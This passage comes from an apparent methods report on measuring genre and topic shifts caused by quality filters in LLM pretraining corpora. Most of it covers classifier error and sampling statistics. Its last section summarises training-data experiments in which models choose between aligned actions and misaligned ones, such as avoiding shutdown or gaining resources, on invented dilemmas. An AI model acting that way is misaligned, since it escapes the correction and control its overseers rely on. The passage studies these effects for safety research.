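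The register classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a page, while the median English page in CORE has around 800. WebOrganizer's classifiers read up to 8,192. If a long page opens with a blogger's introduction and continues with a short story, the register classifier may never reach the story.

The Machine-translated label needs particular caution in English. English CORE contains no machine-translated pages, so the classifier learned this category entirely from other languages. The English test scores therefore do not measure how often the classifier finds machine translation or how often it mistakes clumsy human writing for it.

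### How well do classifiers and people agree?

On English test pages, the multilingual classifier reaches an F1 score of 72% over all 25 labels and 75% over the nine main registers. English scores lowest of the five training languages, which average 77%. A version trained only on English reaches 74%. Henriksson and colleagues suspect that the other languages slightly hurt the English results because trained experts labelled the pages in those languages, while crowd workers labelled the English ones.

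Common registers dominate these scores. If every label counts equally, the English score over all 25 labels falls to 67%, so the classifier does worse on rare registers on average. However, earlier classifiers recognised some rare registers well, such as recipes and encyclopedia articles, because their wording is distinctive.

To test the effect of ambiguous pages, Henriksson and colleagues used a tool that flags a page when its human label conflicts strongly with the predictions of models trained on other pages. It flagged 24% of the pages, and the classifier scored 39% on the flagged English pages and 84% on the rest. They conclude that the ambiguity of web text, not the weakness of the models, limits performance. This result is weak support for that conclusion, because removing pages that models get wrong is bound to raise the score on the rest. A better argument is that models of very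 different sizes, including one that read 2,048 tokens, all scored about the same.

Leaving out uncertain pages flatters WebOrganizer's accuracy figures in the same way.

Human agreement on registers varies with who does the labelling:

| Corpus | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| English | Four crowd workers per page | At least three agreed on 69% of pages |
| French | Trained experts, some pages labelled twice | 78% |
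| Finnish | Trained experts, some pages labelled twice | 80% |
| Swedish | Trained experts, some pages labelled twice | 84% |

The English figure measures something different from the others, and none of the four corrects for chance agreement. Henriksson and colleagues also cite a Slovenian corpus by Kuzman and colleagues, for which expert annotators carefully double-checked their labels and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71. Alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance. These results look better than the agreement between people in the Essential-Web study, which included more subjective labels. Trained people with written definitions can apply a genre scheme fairly consistently, though at 80% agreement they still label one page in five differently.

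When Henriksson and colleagues put all hybrids into a single "mixed" class, the English F1 score fell from 72% to 65%. Yet a classifier trained and tested only on English hybrids scored 75%, compared with 55% for one trained on single-register pages and tested on hybrids. So a classifier can learn which registers a hybrid combines, but has trouble detecting whether a page is a hybrid. The share of HPLT v2 with several labels, 23.6%, is therefore one of the less certain figures in the register table.

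### What registers and formats hide

The table pairs registers with the WebOrganizer formats that seem closest, going by the written definitions.

| Register | Closest formats |
|---|---|
| News report; sports report | News Article |
| Narrative blog | Personal Blog |
| Other Narrative | Creative Writing (prose); Nonfiction Writing |
| Lyrical | Creative Writing (poems and song lyrics) |
| Review | User Review |
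| Opinion blog; advice | Personal Blog; Nonfiction Writing |
| Religious blog or sermon | Personal Blog; Audio Transcript |
| Interactive discussion | Comment Section; Q&A Forum |
| Spoken | Audio Transcript |
| How-to or instructions | Tutorial |
| Informational description | Knowledge Article; Academic Writing; FAQ; Legal Notices |
| Description with intent to sell | Product Page |
| Editorial | Nonfiction Writing |
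| Machine-translated | None |

For an auditor interested in stories, CORE's biggest gap is that its 25-label version has no label for prose fiction. A short story will most likely get the main label Narrative and no subregister, so it is counted in the same total as news. In an earlier version of the English HPLT v2 text, with fewer cleaning steps, the classifier labelled about 545 billion tokens as Narrative and 404 billion as news. If 10 billion of the Narrative tokens were fiction, a filter that removed half of the fiction and nothing else would lower the Narrative total by less than 1%.

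The ratio of 404 to 545 is approximate, because in the same count descriptions of a thing or person total 781 billion tokens, more than the 695 billion for Informational description, the register that contains them. Hybrids may be counted differently at the two levels, in which case some of the news falls outside the 545 billion.

The simpler X-GENRE scheme by Kuzman and colleagues has a class for prose and lyrics, but its conversion rules put every CORE page with a Narrative label and no subregister into that class. Henriksson and colleagues object that the language of these pages is closer to informational description, so an auditor who used the converted labels could mistake a lot of factual prose for fiction.

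The opinion register is just as mixed. A filter could replace essays on ethics with restaurant reviews and sermons without changing the register's total. The subregisters are more useful here because they separate opinion blogs from both reviews and narrative blogs. WebOrganizer, by contrast, can assign the same format to an argument about whether doctors may lie and a holiday diary.

Running both classifiers on the same pages would fill some of these gaps. Pages with the format Creative Writing but without the Lyrical register should be mostly prose fiction, and personal blogs with the opinion blog label should be mostly argument. TurkuNLP's *Web register classification (multilingual model)*, the page that introduces the register classifier, gives its speed as 17 milliseconds per page on one data-centre GPU. At that speed, a sample of a million pages would take about five hours, or less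 if the GPU processed several pages at once. But each combined category would contain errors from both classifiers.

Neither scheme records who wrote a page. *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024), an earlier audit of filters, used website owners' descriptions of themselves as labels. Such labels can show whether a filter favours some kinds of author, such as academics over tradespeople, even when their pages have the same format. They are less well suited to questions about genre, because a novelist's description of herself applies equally to her stories, tour dates and online shop. Sites without a description also drop out of the audit.

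### What happens when a model reads only one register?

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used the HPLT v2 labels to test how each register affects a model's abilities. They trained each 1.71-billion-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens from a single register, subregister or hybrid class. They used the less thoroughly cleaned version of the English text because cleaning rules might have removed more of some registers than of others.

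They tested every model on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. The first column of scores gives each benchmark equal weight, as in their main results. The second comes from the testing software, which counts each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate benchmark, so academic knowledge dominates those scores.

| Training text | Equal weight | MMLU subjects counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Pages labelled both How-to and Informational description | 46.5 | 31.5 |
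| Random sample of all registers | 45.7 | 32.8 |
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2 | 33.0 |
| Opinion | 44.7 | 31.8 |
| How-to or instructions | 44.7 | 29.4 |
| Narrative | 44.1 | 29.7 |
| Informational description | 43.7 | 33.4 |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1 | 29.8 |
| Spoken | 42.2 | 30.4 |
| News report | 41.8 | 30.5 |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3 | 27.7 |
| Machine-translated | 37.4 | 28.1 |
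| Lyrical | 35.8 | 27.1 |

Opinion ranks fourth in both columns, with the random sample included in the ranking. News rises from tenth in the first column to sixth in the second, where it beats Narrative, the register it belongs to. How-to pages fall from fifth to tenth. The finding that news is poor training text therefore depends partly on how much weight academic knowledge gets, while Opinion's good result does not.

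The order changes because different genres help on different benchmarks. The Informational description model did best on MMLU and school science. The How-to model beat almost all others at physical common sense and at continuing everyday scenes, but was among the worst on MMLU. Opinion helped most with social situations, pronouns and everyday knowledge.

Myntti and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of registers. A model trained on equal parts of How-to pages, descriptions, and hybrids of How-to and Informational description averaged 46.6, the same as a model trained on FineWeb. Adding an equal part of Opinion raised the average to 47.5. Adding Narrative as well lowered it to 47.2, and then adding Interactive discussion lowered it to 46.4. They conclude that opinionated text is key to high performance, which is a strong claim to base on one model per mixture. If averages vary between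 runs by 0.25 to 0.5 points, as the earlier noise estimates assumed, the 0.9-point gain from Opinion could still be chance. The gap of nearly three points between Opinion and News is much less likely to be chance.

These training sets also differ in topic, which the experiment did not hold constant. News covers politics and business, while instructions are often about cooking and repairs. The scores also don't measure how useful the best pages in a register would be, and a forum thread picked by a filter may be very different training material from a random one. The DCLM filter raised the shares of comment sections and audio transcripts. The registers closest to those formats did badly here, yet the DCLM filter's selection beat the FineWeb-Edu filter's on Wettig and colleagues' benchmark average.

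All nine benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning. Myntti and colleagues point out that none of them measures the skills a model might gain from poetry. The study also did not test dispositions, such as whether a model deceives users or accepts correction, so Opinion's high rank is not evidence that opinionated text makes a model behave better or worse.

### Drawing and labelling a sample

HPLT's labels describe HPLT's text, and Myntti and colleagues used FineWeb only for comparison scores. To learn the registers of FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, an auditor would have to label pages from those corpora. Labelling by hand is slow, but it lets the auditor add categories that CORE lacks, such as prose fiction.

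The samples should cover the same crawl years. DCLM-Baseline stops at 2022, so later FineWeb pages have no counterpart in it. When Burchell and colleagues inspected HPLT v2 in 22 languages, they drew 50 random documents per language from each of four groups, split by crawl age and by source (Common Crawl or the Internet Archive). About 10% of documents looked unnatural on average, but the rate in the newer Common Crawl group was roughly half that of the other three. A sample with more recent pages could therefore look cleaner regardless of the quality filter.

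It also helps to divide each corpus by WebOrganizer format and take extra pages from the rare ones. The auditor then has to weight the results:

share = Σ Wₕ pₕ

Here Wₕ is format h's share of the corpus, and pₕ is the fraction of the sampled text in that format that annotators call fiction. Suppose Creative Writing is 2% of a corpus, and 60% of it is fiction, compared with 1% of everything else. Fiction's share of the corpus is then 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.2%. Nearly half of that fiction is outside Creative Writing, so an auditor who sampled only that format would miss it.

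One sample can cover both FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, which is the part of FineWeb that the filter kept. The auditor can draw pages from all of FineWeb, draw extra pages from FineWeb-Edu, and record which draw each page came from. DCLM-Baseline needs a separate sample, and its pages should be mixed with the others in random order.

Annotators should not know which corpus a page came from or how a filter scored it, because someone who expects FineWeb-Edu to be educational may label too many pages as textbooks. Hiding the name may not be enough, since the blank lines between sentences that Mansour and Heckel noticed in DCLM-Baseline could reveal the corpus. Stripping out all line breaks would make poems harder to recognise, but the auditor can remove this clue by extracting every sampled page again with one tool. The auditor can also ask annotators to guess each page's source after they have labelled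 it. If they guess much better than chance, this suggests that the blinding failed, although they may also guess well because some kinds of text really are more common in one corpus.

Annotators should be able to choose two registers for a page, or none; the experts who labelled the Finnish pages could choose up to two. The auditor must decide beforehand how to count a page with two labels. Counting it as a whole page under both makes the shares add up to more than 100%, while counting it as half a page under each understates how many pages contain each register. Either rule works if the auditor applies it to all three corpora.

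At least two people should label each page independently, and the auditor should publish every set of labels. The English CORE team accepted a label once two of the four workers agreed on it, which gives tidy data but hides how much the workers disagreed about a page. *Beyond the English Web* (2021), by Repo, Skantsi and colleagues, at least keeps a separate class for pages whose register the annotators could not agree on.

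Reporting each annotator's results separately can also strengthen a finding. Suppose one annotator puts fiction at 3% of FineWeb and 2% of FineWeb-Edu, and a stricter one finds 1.5% and 1%. They disagree on the amount of fiction, but both find that filtering cut its share by a third. If one found a rise and the other a fall, the sample would not show whether filtering raised or lowered fiction's share, however well the annotators agreed overall.

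Overall agreement is nearly meaningless for rare labels. If two annotators each mark 2% of pages as fiction and never pick the same page, they still agree on 96% of the sample. The auditor should report chance-corrected agreement for each label and the number of pages to which both annotators assigned it.

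## How far can labelling and sampling errors distort a measured shift?

An audit counts labels, some of which are wrong, and most audits count them in a sample rather than the whole corpus. How much these errors distort a measured shift depends mainly on how common the category is. A classifier that measures a change in creative writing tolerably well can get the direction of change wrong for a kind of text twenty times rarer.

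### What a label classifier measures

Two error rates matter for each category. Sensitivity is the fraction of the category's documents that get the right label. The false-positive rate is the fraction of all other documents that wrongly get that label. Together they determine the measured share:

measured share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The table applies this to three invented cases with a sensitivity of 85%. The true shares in the first row are Wettig and colleagues' published figures for Creative Writing in the pool and in the DCLM filter's selection, treated here as error-free.

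| True shares | False-positive rates | Measured shares | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% → 5.4% | 0.5% in both | 2.11% → 5.06% | 2.8-fold rise | 2.4-fold rise |
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.5% in both | 0.585% → 0.669% | 2-fold rise | 1.14-fold rise |
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.5%, then 0.3% | 0.585% → 0.469% | 2-fold rise | 20% fall |

False positives do nearly all of this damage. If there were none, the classifier would find 85% of the category in each corpus and the ratio would be exact. With them, the measured ratio is

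(true share after + c) / (true share before + c), where c = false-positive rate / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here c is 0.59 percentage points, which is small beside 5.4% but much larger than 0.1%. At a true share of 0.1%, a million documents include 1,000 that belong in the category. The classifier finds 850 of them and wrongly adds 4,995 others, so 85% of the documents it puts in the category do not belong there. To measure the doubling as at least a 1.8-fold rise, the classifier could wrongly add no more than about one in 4,700 of the documents outside the category.

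In the last row, the drop in false positives outweighs the real increase. A much smaller drop, from 0.5% to 0.415%, would hide the doubling completely.

A false-positive rate of 0.5% is not a pessimistic assumption. WebOrganizer's format classifier disagreed with the large model on 8.2% of the clear test pages. Each wrong label is a false positive for exactly one of the 24 formats, so these disagreements average 0.34% of pages per format. That figure excludes the unclear pages and the large model's own mistakes.

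### Why error rates differ between corpora

Wettig and colleagues tested their classifiers only on unfiltered text from the DCLM project, so the error rates may differ on any filtered corpus or on FineWeb, which uses a different extraction tool.

Document length also affects how much text a classifier can use. Mansour and Heckel found median lengths of 410 tokens in FineWeb, 597 in FineWeb-Edu and 665 in DCLM-Baseline. The CORE register classifier processes only the first 512 tokens, which covers the whole of most FineWeb documents but only the beginning of most documents in the other two corpora. Longer texts also contain more clues. Mansour and Heckel's source classifier became steadily more accurate as documents grew towards 2,000 tokens, and a label classifier may well do so too.

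WebOrganizer's format classifier makes more mistakes without URLs, so an auditor who has URLs for only one of two corpora should label both with the text-only version.

The quality filter can change the error rates even if the classifier treats every individual page exactly as before. A false-positive rate is an average over all the kinds of page outside the category, and the filter changes their proportions. Suppose a classifier for science fiction mislabels 2.5% of product pages, because many of them are blurbs for novels, and 0.24% of everything else. Product pages made up 11.5% of the WebOrganizer pool and 2.8% of the DCLM filter's selection:

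- pool: 0.115 × 2.5% + 0.885 × 0.24% = 0.50%
- selection: 0.028 × 2.5% + 0.972 × 0.24% = 0.30%

These false-positive rates turned a doubling into a 20% fall. The shift in product pages is real, and only the two mislabelling rates are invented.

### Correcting with known error rates

An auditor who knows the error rates can solve the first equation for the true share. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

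estimated share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the first case it recovers the assumed true shares: (2.11 − 0.5) / 0.845 = 1.9% and (5.06 − 0.5) / 0.845 = 5.4%. It also recovers 0.1% and 0.2% in the other two cases, provided that the auditor uses each corpus's own error rates. The published shares for Creative Writing are themselves measured, so if the classifier had these error rates, the true shares would be 1.7% and 5.8%, a 3.5-fold rise.

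The correction can go wrong when the auditor measures error rates on one corpus and reuses them on another. In the last case, the auditor subtracts 0.5% from a measured share of 0.469% and ends up with an estimate of about −0.04%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimator turns negative whenever the measured share is below the assumed false-positive rate. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. An auditor who did that here would report that a category had disappeared when it had doubled.

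Some failures are harder to spot. Suppose the true share is 0.1% in both corpora, but the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% in the first to 0.6% in the second. If the estimator still uses the old rate, it gives 0.22% for the second corpus, and the auditor wrongly reports that the share has doubled.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula for this error. In the terms used here, it is

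error = [share × change in sensitivity + (1 − share) × change in false-positive rate] / (old sensitivity − old false-positive rate)

For a rare category, the second term dominates. A change of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate shifts the estimate by about 0.12 percentage points, which is more than the total share of a category that makes up 0.1% of the corpus.

Fiedler also shows the problem with real data, in which Mistral Large judged whether two models' reasoning on biology questions led to the right answer. Gemma 3 was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5, but the judge accepted only 74.6% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 98.8% of Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

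This judge was much worse than a typical label classifier. The correction divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and is 0.845 in the invented cases, so a given mismatch would distort a corpus audit less. But Gemma's and Qwen's accuracies were both above 70%, so an error of a few points would have been tolerable. In a corpus audit, the same error would be larger than a rare category's entire share.

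If the auditor has good reason to think both corpora have the same error rates, the difference between shares is safer than their ratio. Subtracting one measured share from the other cancels the false-positive rate, and (0.669 − 0.585) / 0.845 gives the true rise of 0.1 points. Calculating amplification still requires an accurate false-positive rate, because amplification depends on the starting share.

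### Using the full confusion matrix

Adjusted counting extends the same idea to many categories. The auditor first estimates a confusion matrix, whose entry cᵢⱼ is the probability that a document truly in category i gets label j. The measured shares mⱼ then depend on the true shares πᵢ:

mⱼ = Σ πᵢ cᵢⱼ

With 24 categories, this gives 24 equations in 24 unknowns, and inverting the matrix solves them. With two categories, the result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

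This method can handle the science fiction example if the mislabelling rates for product pages and for other pages each stay the same, even if their average changes. Suppose the auditor knows those rates and finds that product pages make up 2.8% of the selection. The classifier labels 0.473% of the selection as science fiction. Mislabelled product pages account for 0.07 percentage points of this and other mislabelled pages for 0.233, which leaves 0.17 points of correctly labelled stories. Dividing that by the classifier's sensitivity of 85% gives the true share of 0.2%.

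The assumption can still fail, because filters also select among pages within a category. If a filter discards bare price lists and keeps product pages with a long plot summary, the classifier will mislabel the surviving product pages more often. Estimating the matrix also takes a lot of work. WebOrganizer's 24 formats give 576 possible pairs of true and assigned format, and Wettig and colleagues report only average and worst-category accuracy. An auditor would need enough hand-labelled pages from even the rarest format to estimate how often the classifier gives them each of the 24 labels.

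### Hand-labelling a sample from each corpus

Prediction-powered inference avoids assumptions about the classifier's errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small hand-labelled sample with a large number of machine labels. For a category's share, the estimate is

machine share in the corpus − (machine share in the sample − hand-labelled share in the sample)

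Suppose a classifier gives a label to 0.585% of a corpus. In a random sample of 20,000 documents, it labels 117, but people checking the sample find 20 that belong in the category. The classifier therefore overcounts by 97 documents, or 0.485% of the sample. Subtracting this from 0.585% gives an estimate of 0.1% for the corpus.

This method works however the errors arise, but the sample must be drawn at random from the corpus being measured, so comparing two corpora requires two samples. Fiedler proves that if an auditor reuses one sample for both corpora and adjusts the method to stay unbiased, the method becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator and relies on the same assumptions.

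For rare categories, the basic method has a further problem. *PPI++* (2023) warns that inaccurate machine labels can make its intervals wider than those from the hand labels alone, and proposes a weight λ to prevent this:

hand-labelled share in the sample + λ × (machine share in the corpus − machine share in the sample)

At λ = 0, the estimate ignores the classifier, and at λ = 1, it is the basic method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all these estimators. With the invented error rates, 20,000 hand-labelled documents and machine labels for the whole corpus, the formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points:

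| Method | True share 5.4% | True share 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels only | 0.160 | 0.022 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.078 | 0.021 |

For the common category, adding machine labels halves the error, as would using about four times as many hand labels. For the rare one, the first two corrections give estimates more than twice as noisy as those from hand labels alone. PPI++ sets λ to about 0.15 and improves the estimate only as much as 14% more hand labels would. A classifier with a 0.5% false-positive rate is therefore almost useless for measuring a category that makes up 0.1% of the corpus, even with the right statistical correction.

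All these methods also assume the hand labels are correct. Trained annotators disagree about the genre of roughly one page in five, so a correction can only move the estimate towards the figure that the people who did the labelling would reach if they labelled every page.

### Searching for rare text with a keyword screen

When the target text is rare, a better approach is to narrow the set of documents before classifying them. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) measured how many Texas crash reports mention that someone involved was pregnant, and found about 0.11% of 5 million. A false-positive rate of 0.5% across all the reports would have produced 25,000 false cases, nearly five times the number of real cases.

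They proceeded in three steps:

1. A search for words such as "pregnan" and "trimester", along with vaguer ones such as "expecting", flagged 6,840 reports.
2. A model read the flagged reports and accepted 5,333. People checked a sample of its decisions, without seeing its answers, to estimate the error rates within the flagged group.
3. The model also read 499,306 random reports from the unflagged remainder, and people checked every positive or borderline case it found there.

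The final estimate was 5,467 reports, with a 95% interval of 5,306 to 5,577. Rafe and Das applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only to the flagged reports. Nearly four in five of those were real cases, so a small error in the false-positive rate had little effect on the estimate.

Pregnancy suits this method because people describe it with a small set of words. If the screen misses half of a category that people describe in more varied words, the auditor has to find that half among the unflagged documents, where it is even rarer than in the whole corpus.

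### How many documents does a comparison need?

Random error would remain even with perfect labels. To compare true shares p₁ and p₂, the number of documents needed from each corpus is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, so the test wrongly reports a difference one time in 20 when there is none. The 0.84 sets 80% power, so the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five. Distinguishing a share of 1.9% from one of 5.4% takes about 450 documents per corpus, while distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

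A sample of 23,500 documents from each corpus would include only about 24 from the category in one corpus and 47 in the other. The estimated ratio would be around 2, but its 95% interval would run from about 1.2 to 3.3. At one minute per document, a single annotator would need almost 800 hours to label both samples.

With the invented classifier and equal false-positive rates, the same comparison needs about 137,000 documents per corpus, because the measured shares of 0.585% and 0.669% are closer together relative to their sampling noise. Machine labels are cheap enough to make this feasible. But a larger sample does not correct for unequal error rates. When the false-positive rate fell to 0.3%, a sample of ten million documents would only make the auditor more confident in the spurious 20% fall.

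#### Pages from the same website

The formula assumes a simple random sample from the whole corpus. Taking several pages per website raises the number of documents needed, as it does for classifier scores. With five pages per site and a correlation of 0.2 between pages from the same site, the required sample rises from 23,500 documents to about 42,300.

Websites also matter when the auditor wants to predict how a filter would treat another crawl. If one fiction archive hosts half of the stories in a rare category, the result depends largely on how the filter treats that archive, and a crawl without it could give a very different result. This uncertainty would remain even if the auditor counted every page in the first corpus.

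A cluster bootstrap accounts for the similarity between pages from the same website. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses one to estimate how often different reviews of the same scientific paper make similar points. The procedure redraws whole papers at random 10,000 times, redraws the classifier's error rates each time, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to each result. An auditor could redraw whole websites in the same way. For FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, each redraw should use the same sites in both corpora, because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb.

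Redrawing the error rates matters because they are often estimated from only a few mistakes. In that study, the false-positive rate of 3.2% came from three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%.

#### Many categories at once

WebOrganizer has 48 categories. If a filter changed none of their shares, testing each at the 5% level would still produce 2.4 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 91%. Testing all 576 topic-format pairs would produce about 29 false alarms on average.

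The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 48 tests, an auditor needs about 51,000 documents per corpus, instead of 23,500, to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%. An auditor who names one category of interest before looking at the data can avoid this increase.

For common categories, significance tests are not very informative, because quality filters change almost every share and a large enough sample will make those changes statistically significant. The size of the change and its uncertainty interval are more useful. Picking out the most amplified of many rare categories is riskier, because the top category probably ranks first partly by luck and its amplification is likely to shrink in a new sample.

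### Documents or tokens?

An audit can also find two different shifts in the same data, depending on whether it counts documents or tokens. The two shares are related by

token share = document share × (category's mean length / corpus's mean length)

Suppose stories make up 2% of the documents in all three corpora and always average 3,000 tokens. The mean lengths that Mansour and Heckel measured then give:

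| | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean document length, tokens | 700 | 1,059 | 1,235 |
| Stories, share of documents | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Stories, share of tokens | 8.6% | 5.7% | 4.9% |

Fiction makes up the same share of documents in all three corpora, but its share of tokens is a third lower in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, and 43% lower in DCLM-Baseline. This is because stories are the same length in all three, while other documents are longer in the two filtered corpora. The retention rate also depends on the unit, as FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of FineWeb's tokens but about 6% of its documents.

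Token shares are harder to estimate than document shares from a sample of documents, because document lengths vary so much. In FineWeb, the standard deviation of length is 1,540 tokens, more than twice the mean, and the longest of the 100,000 documents that Mansour and Heckel sampled has 118,422 tokens, as many as 169 average documents. If length is unrelated to category, telling apart token shares of 0.1% and 0.2% in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu takes about 117,000 documents per corpus, five times as many as for document shares. The auditor can avoid most of this extra work by picking random tokens and labelling the documents that contain them. A document's chance of being drawn is then proportional to its length, so the fraction of draws in a category directly estimates its token share.

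The error rates must use the same unit as the share. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an automatic judge for customer-service-style agents, measured the judge's sensitivity per type of fault but its flags per turn of conversation, so it treats its corrected figures as rough orders of magnitude. The same mismatch can occur in a corpus audit between documents and tokens. If half of the stories have 500 tokens each and half have 4,500, and the classifier finds 75% of the short ones and 95% of the long ones, its sensitivity is 85% by documents and 93% by tokens.

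## Can these methods detect shifts in alignment-relevant content?

The main evidence that such content matters comes from Tice and colleagues, who varied the text about AI in the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of DCLM data, then on 50 billion more that included longer and higher-quality text. They tested the models on 4,174 invented dilemmas in which an AI must choose between two actions. The misaligned action would serve many possible goals, for instance by helping the AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. A language model wrote 2,671 of the dilemmas from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from textbook material.

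| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discourse removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% synthetic text on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% synthetic text on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row matters most for an audit because it concerns text that was already on the web. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the drop to 31% reflects a preference for the aligned action, not just ignorance about AI. The result still warrants caution. Tice and colleagues replaced the removed documents with repeats of others, so the filtered model was trained on 453.5 billion distinct tokens instead of 500 billion. They also trained only one model per condition, at about 20,000 GPU-hours each.

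The last row does not show that AI discourse starts to matter at 1% of a corpus. For each article question, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents, or nearly 2 million tokens, describing an AI that faces a similar dilemma and chooses well. No natural corpus would contain that much text about such similar dilemmas. They generated nothing for the textbook questions, so the improvement there shows that the effect generalizes to new dilemmas, though ones of much the same kind.

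Timing also mattered. Adding the same synthetic text at the very end of training cut misaligned choices on the article questions to 0.9% with only 500 million tokens, a tenth of the amount in the table's last row. The text's share of a corpus therefore isn't enough to predict its effect.

Fiction had much less effect than the scenario documents. Tice and colleagues tried 881 million tokens of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They suggest the scenarios may have worked better because they resemble the test questions, or because most of a novel is about other things.

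The effect can even reverse. After assistant training, and when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 21% for the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI. An auditor who finds that a filter doubled the amount of hostile AI fiction therefore cannot conclude that an assistant trained on the filtered corpus will behave worse.

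OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) partially replicated this result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another copy on the same amount of the misaligned ones. A third copy got neither. All three then had reasoning training but no safety training. On the questions by Tice and colleagues, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. On tests of realistic conversations and agent tasks, OpenAI found no consistent difference between the aligned and misaligned copies.

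OpenAI did not test removing natural AI discourse, and nobody seems to have repeated that experiment. Neither study varied moral philosophy, forum argument or personal advice. Such text could plausibly shape a model's dispositions, but these experiments give no evidence that it does.

### What the blocklist counts

Tice and colleagues removed AI discourse with a keyword blocklist of 685 terms in nine groups. The blocklist flags a document that contains any one of 221 terms, which include the names of fictional machines such as Skynet, AI companies and AI safety organisations, and technical terms such as "RLHF", a training method. The other 464 terms flag a document only in combination: it must contain a word for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and a word from one of four other groups, such as "kills", "dangerous", "goals" or "extinction". The two words can be anywhere in the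 document.

The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. Tice and colleagues tuned it on 529 documents they labelled by hand, 230 of which showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people. They aimed to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. They found many of the 529 by searching DCLM for science fiction terms, so the test provides little evidence about stories that use none of the usual words.

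They deliberately favoured recall (catching as much as possible) over precision, and they give no false-positive rate. The example terms suggest that it is substantial:

- "Transformer" is a type of neural network, but also a piece of electrical equipment and a toy.
- "LLM" is also a law degree.
- "MIRI" is an AI safety institute and an instrument on the James Webb Space Telescope.
- A review of a robot vacuum cleaner would be flagged for calling stairs dangerous.

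Flagged documents mainly covered science, software, biology and ecology, and military and government matters. Ecology pages may have been flagged for words like "extinction". Tice and colleagues print an excerpt from one flagged podcast transcript. It is mostly an advertisement for a networking course, followed by a guest's remark that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with an equally intelligent species.

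So 9.30% is the share of tokens the list flagged, not the share of AI discourse in the corpus. It is an upper limit on that share if the list missed almost nothing. If the true share were 1%, about eight in nine flagged tokens would be false positives.

The two-word rule also makes comparisons between corpora unreliable, because long documents are more likely to contain both words by chance. Suppose a page mentions a robot once, and harmless uses of the negative words occur at random about once per 1,000 tokens. The rule flags this page with probability 1 − e^(−L/1000), where L is its length in tokens. At the average lengths that Mansour and Heckel measured, this gives 50% for FineWeb, 65% for FineWeb-Edu and 71% for DCLM-Baseline. The blocklist would therefore indicate more hostile AI discourse in the two filtered corpora even if only document length had changed.

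### Where five kinds of content end up

This table follows the written definitions of the categories. The classifiers might choose differently for some pages.

| Content | WebOrganizer topics | WebOrganizer formats | CORE registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-fiction on AI risk | Science & Technology, Software, Politics, Literature | News Article, Nonfiction Writing, Personal Blog, Academic Writing, Audio Transcript | News report, opinion blog, research article, interview |
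| Fiction with AI characters | Whatever the story is about | Creative Writing | Narrative, with no subregister |
| Moral philosophy | Literature, Religion, Politics, Health | Nonfiction Writing, Academic Writing, Personal Blog | Opinion blog, sermon, research article |
| Forum argument | Any | Comment Section, Q&A Forum | Interactive discussion |
| First-person advice | Social Life, Health, Finance & Business and others | Personal Blog, Comment Section, Q&A Forum | Advice, narrative blog |

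None of the five has its own category, and how much this matters depends on what else is in the category. If the content of interest makes up a fraction *a* of a category's text, doubling that content raises the category's share by only a factor of 1 + *a*, assuming the extra text displaces text from other categories.

Nobody has measured *a* for any of the five, so the next table uses invented values for this share of the pool. It also assumes, generously, that all of the content falls in one category. Wettig and colleagues measured the categories' pool shares and amplifications, the sample sizes come from the formula in the previous section, and the two verdict columns are inferences.

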